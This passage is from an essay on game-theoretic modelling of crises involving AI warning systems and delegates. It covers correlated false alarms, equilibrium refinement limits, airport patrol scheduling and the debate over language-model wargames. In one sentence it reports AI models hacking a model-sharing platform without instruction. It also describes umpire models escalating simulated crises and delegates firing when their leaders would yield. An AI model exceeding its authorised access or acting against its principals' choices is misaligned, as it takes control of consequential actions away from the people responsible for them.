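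Suppose two states each have an AI warning system that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and each considers the plan "strike if our system raises an alarm". If the errors are independent, a state with a false alarm sees only a 5% chance that its rival has one too, so it prefers not to strike and the plan is not an equilibrium. Now suppose both states use the same model, and when one system raises a false alarm, the other does too 80% of the time. A state with a false alarm then sees an 80% chance that its rival is about to strike, so it strikes even though it knows the alarm is false. The plan is now an equilibrium, with a 6% risk of war.

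A dangerous equilibrium appears once more than a third of each side's false alarms coincide with the other's, although it also remains an equilibrium for both states to hold back whatever their systems report. Harsanyi's framework can represent such correlations because the prior covers every combination of types, but many applied models assume independent types to simplify the mathematics. An analyst who used one of these models for two states with the same supplier would miss the dangerous equilibrium.

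### Predictions that depend on distant beliefs

The attack example can have both a calm equilibrium and one in which everyone strikes, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which are extra rules for discarding some of a game's equilibria. In 2007 the economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a theorem that limits what such rules can achieve.

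An action is defensible if a player could justify it by some chain of reasoning about opponents who are themselves rational. Under the theorem, a tiny change in a player's beliefs can make any defensible action the only defensible one. The change may be only in the player's beliefs about beliefs many levels down. The theorem applies to games where the players can't completely rule out any payoffs, so each action might turn out to be best whatever the others do. In these games, no refinement can favour one defensible action over another in a way that survives every small change in beliefs.

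Suppose k = 2 and State 1 is sure that neither side wants to attack, sure that State 2 is sure of this, and so on for nine levels. At the tenth level, an imagined state sees a 40% chance that its rival wants to attack. It strikes, because 40% is above one third. A state that is sure of facing it must strike as well, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to State 1, which also strikes. If only the tenth level changes, so that the imagined state sees a 70% chance that its rival's missiles don't work, it does not strike, and by the same argument neither does State 1. No intelligence agency could hope to discover which of these beliefs a rival has at the tenth level.

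The best reply is that such chains work only if beliefs stay private. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that players can often rely on less than perfect common knowledge. Suppose the two leaders promise restraint at a televised summit, and each side is more than two thirds sure that the other has understood the summit as it has. Each then puts the chance of being struck below one third, so both can refrain from striking. The electronic mail game also suggests that few people reason to the tenth level. The theorem is therefore most worrying for rivals who learn about each other through secret channels and use machines that reason deeply.

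### Conclusions that hold whatever the players know

An analyst who doesn't know what information the players have can look for conclusions that hold whatever it is. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed Bayes correlated equilibrium for this purpose. It uses a hypothetical mediator who knows every player's type and privately recommends an action to each of them, following a rule that everyone knows. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player ever gains by ignoring the recommendation. Bergemann and Morris proved that these rules produce exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the players had some information, of any kind, beyond what the analyst knows they have.

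In the border dispute, suppose the analyst knows that the defender is firm with probability 0.5 but has no idea how good the challenger's AI adviser is. Let the mediator recommend moving with probability a when the defender is firm and b when it is soft. The challenger gains 4 if the defender yields and loses 6 if it fights, so it obeys a recommendation to move only if

0.5 × 4b ≥ 0.5 × 6a.

So a can be at most two thirds, and the risk of war at most 0.5 × 2/3, or one third. However good or bad the adviser is, a challenger that knows how far to trust it can't create a higher risk. The upper limit depends on the prior:

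| Probability that the defender is firm | Highest possible risk of war |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 13% |

The lower limit is always zero, since a perfectly informed challenger never moves against a firm defender.

Sometimes the method shows that a model implies little. In the attack example with k = 2, the probability of war could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on what the two sides observe. The analyst can conclude little more than that the chance of exactly one side striking is at most 44%. Fey and Ramsay's results have a similar purpose, but they hold across bargaining procedures rather than across assumptions about what each side observes.

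### A model without a solved equilibrium

Another way to avoid choosing among equilibria is to let only one player make a strategic choice. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, does this for a hypothetical coalition of four states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. An adversary that wants to attack gains B if the coalition fails to retaliate and loses C if it does. It attacks if the probability of retaliation, R, satisfies

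R < B / (B + C).

Each member of the coalition votes to retaliate with one probability after a real attack and a lower one after a false alarm, without calculating anything. Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of these probabilities. Equal weights separated real attacks from false alarms best on average, and giving one state all the power did worst.

Aambø recommends retaliating when two of the four members vote for it, and calls this majority rule, although by the paper's own definition a majority of four is three. The difference is important. Suppose each member votes to retaliate 85% of the time after a real attack and 5% of the time after a false alarm:

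| Rule | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Two votes needed** | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| **Three votes needed** | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| **Either rule, if all four rely on one AI system** | 85% | 5% |

Aambø chose a threshold of two votes by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the real-attack rate, which weights the two equally. But a coalition with nuclear weapons would probably prefer three votes, accepting somewhat less certain retaliation to make accidental retaliation almost 30 times rarer. That threshold would still deter any adversary whose possible gain was less than eight times its possible loss.

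The last row drops the assumption that members err independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely to hold in practice. If all four governments take their assessments from one system, they all vote the same way and the vote adds no protection. The model also assumes that retaliation follows a vote, but members might no longer want to retaliate once deterrence had failed, the same problem that made the soft defender's threat empty.

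### Actions and events that nobody listed

Harsanyi's method of treating an unavailable action as an available one with a ruinous payoff works only for actions the modeller has thought of. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders didn't know that Soviet forces on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, or that Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes. A game drawn up in Washington that week would have left out the use of these weapons, which was among the moves that mattered most.

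AI systems add to the problem because they find moves that their owners did not intend. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Analysts can easily add a branch for this to their next game model, but it won't help with the next move nobody intended.

An analyst can still calculate how likely an unlisted event would have to be to overturn a conclusion. After a reassuring report, moving is worth 1.5 to the challenger. If a response nobody has thought of would mean a loss of 20, moving is worthwhile only if the chance of that response is below 1.5/21.5, or about 7%. For a loss of 100, the limit is about 1.5%. Dam's limit on unseen third parties works the same way. These limits show how confident leaders need to be that there won't be a surprise, but they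 don't estimate how likely one is.

### Numbers that nobody can measure

Even the listed payoffs and probabilities are mostly guesses. Harsanyi's framework represents a government with no idea whether its rival is firm in the same way as one with good evidence that the odds are fifty-fifty. *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* distinguishes the two by giving players a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. Suppose the challenger knows only that the probability of the defender being firm is between 0.3 and 0.5. The expected payoff from moving then ranges from 1 to −1. A challenger that judges each option by its worst case stays out, while one that uses the midpoint of 0.4 is indifferent between moving and staying out.

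Doubt about payoffs has a similar effect. If the challenger's loss in a war could be anything from 4 to 12, its threshold for moving is between 0.25 and 0.5. The analyst can predict a move if the probability of firmness is below 0.25 and restraint if it is above 0.5, but cannot predict the challenger's choice between those values.

Security agencies have used Bayesian games successfully where they had better numbers to put into the model. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program developed at the University of Southern California, to choose when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. The program models this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other, whose type is hidden, observes it and responds. The police commit to a randomized schedule, and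 an attacker who has watched the patrols picks a target.

In a small version, one dog team guards one of two airport terminals. The airport loses 6 if the large terminal is attacked and 3 if the small one is, the attacker gains the same amount, and a guarded terminal is safe. If the team always guards the large terminal, the attacker attacks the small one and the airport loses 3. If the team chooses by coin toss, the attacker attacks the large one and the average loss is again 3. If the team guards the large terminal two thirds of the time, the attacker expects to gain 2 from either target, so the average loss falls to 2.

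The real problem is much larger, because eight terminals and four possible types of attacker give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses. ARMOR's algorithm avoids listing these combinations by representing each type's response separately within a single optimisation problem. PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard introduced in Boston in 2011 to schedule harbour patrols, does not assume a perfectly rational attacker. In its model, the attacker chooses better targets more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes.

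In simulations, ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules that treated every target alike. Checkpoints at the airport also found several guns, though checkpoints on the old schedules might have found them too. In Boston, a team playing attackers judged the patrols a better deterrent after PROTECT than before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats. These results don't measure how many attacks the systems prevented, because terrorist attacks on any one airport or harbour are too rare. The simulations also used the same kind of expert payoff estimates as the programs.

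The patrols recur every day, however, so the agencies could compare schedules and correct impractical ones. They also had a fixed map of targets and a short list of actions, and they could stick to a random schedule long enough for an attacker to learn it. A government in a nuclear crisis has none of these advantages. Its rival is also making commitments, and the government can't repeat the crisis to check its estimates.

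### Wargames as a source of numbers

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) object to taking probabilities from open-ended wargames run by language models, which analysts may be tempted to do because real crises provide so little data. In these games, players can attempt anything, and an umpire decides what happens. If models fill both roles, the text they generate determines both what each side tries to do and what happens in the simulated world.

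Matlin and Riedl name five ways these games can fail. Leaders who had already chosen war could cite a favourable game as independent advice (decision laundering). An umpire might give rulings that nobody could check (adjudication opacity). A model playing a cautious minister might start to sound like every other character (role collapse). An umpire might rule that a warning shot had sunk a ship, so that the umpire, rather than either player, escalated the crisis (escalation-through-adjudication). The players might also never think of the move that would end the crisis (failure of strategic imagination).

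That last failure could easily reverse a conclusion. Suppose the defender fights in 45 of 100 simulated border disputes, and the challenger stays out if the probability that the defender is firm exceeds 0.4. An analyst who used 0.45 as that probability would predict that the challenger stays out. But if ten of those fights began with an umpire's exaggeration, the right figure is 0.35 and the challenger should move. Running 10,000 games would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

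Matlin and Riedl conclude that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argue that ordinary benchmarks can't supply one. The wargames themselves can't either, because they can expose failures but can't show that none remain.

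Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that wargames exist to study human judgement, whereas a game between language models provides data about language models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, analyse debriefings and help umpires judge unusual moves. Helping umpires puts AI close to the role that most worries Matlin and Riedl, though under human supervision. Cohen doubts that models can stand in for people who bear grudges, forget things and care about survival.

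League and Dawson defend the use of AI players, arguing that such games should be compared with human wargames, which are expensive, hard to control and rarely repeated often enough to support statistics. With AI players, researchers can specify each player's background, keep the same version of the model throughout and run hundreds of games in hours. League and Dawson accept that the results need calibration against something outside the model, and suggest human play, historical cases and calculated equilibria, but they concede that there has been no nuclear war to calibrate against. Payne also says the value of such games for theory depends on first establishing where models do and do not reason like people.

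The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are asking different questions. Cohen makes an exception for cases where governments replace human decision-makers with language models, and Matlin and Riedl recommend wargames for stress-testing AI systems that influence decisions. If a state delegates decisions to an AI, a game played by the same model with the same instructions is relevant evidence about how that AI would act. The game is poor evidence about how the rival's president would act, and it does not give the probability of war.

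### What an analyst can properly do

An analyst can use the models to compare mechanisms, since a policy that helps under one mechanism may do harm under another. One such policy is letting rivals inspect each other's AI delegates. If both sides fear a surprise attack, an inspection that proves a delegate can't strike first will calm them. If they are bargaining, a visibly tough delegate wins concessions, but when both delegates are rigidly committed, there can be no deal that both sides will accept. If a strong state can use the inspection to prove its strength, a weak state that refuses inspection may invite an attack. The analyst has to find evidence of which mechanism is at work before recommending inspections.

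The other useful exercise is to vary each assumption and see which one drives the result. In the border dispute with an AI adviser, the risk of war changes as follows:

| Change to the original example | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| **None** | 10% |
| **War would cost the challenger 10 instead of 6** | 10% |
| **The defender is firm with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5** | 12% |
| **The defender's delegate opens fire in 15% of cases where its leaders would yield** | 14.5% |
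| **The adviser always sends a reassuring message, and the challenger knows it** | 0 |
| **The adviser always sends a reassuring message, and the challenger trusts it** | 50% |

The risk here is the same for any cost of war between 2 and 12, although analysts might argue about that number longest. The risk depends most on whether the challenger's leaders know how their own adviser behaves. This result is worth reporting even if nobody believes the 10%, and a government can investigate how its own adviser behaves by testing the system.

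Changing one assumption at a time can still mislead. Raising the chance that the defender is firm increases the risk of war, and so does assuming a delegate that sometimes opens fire. Together, the two changes raise the chance of a fight after a reassuring report to 43%. That is above the challenger's threshold, so the challenger stays out and the risk of war falls to zero. The analyst should also vary the assumptions in pairs, at least those that bring a player close to changing its decision.
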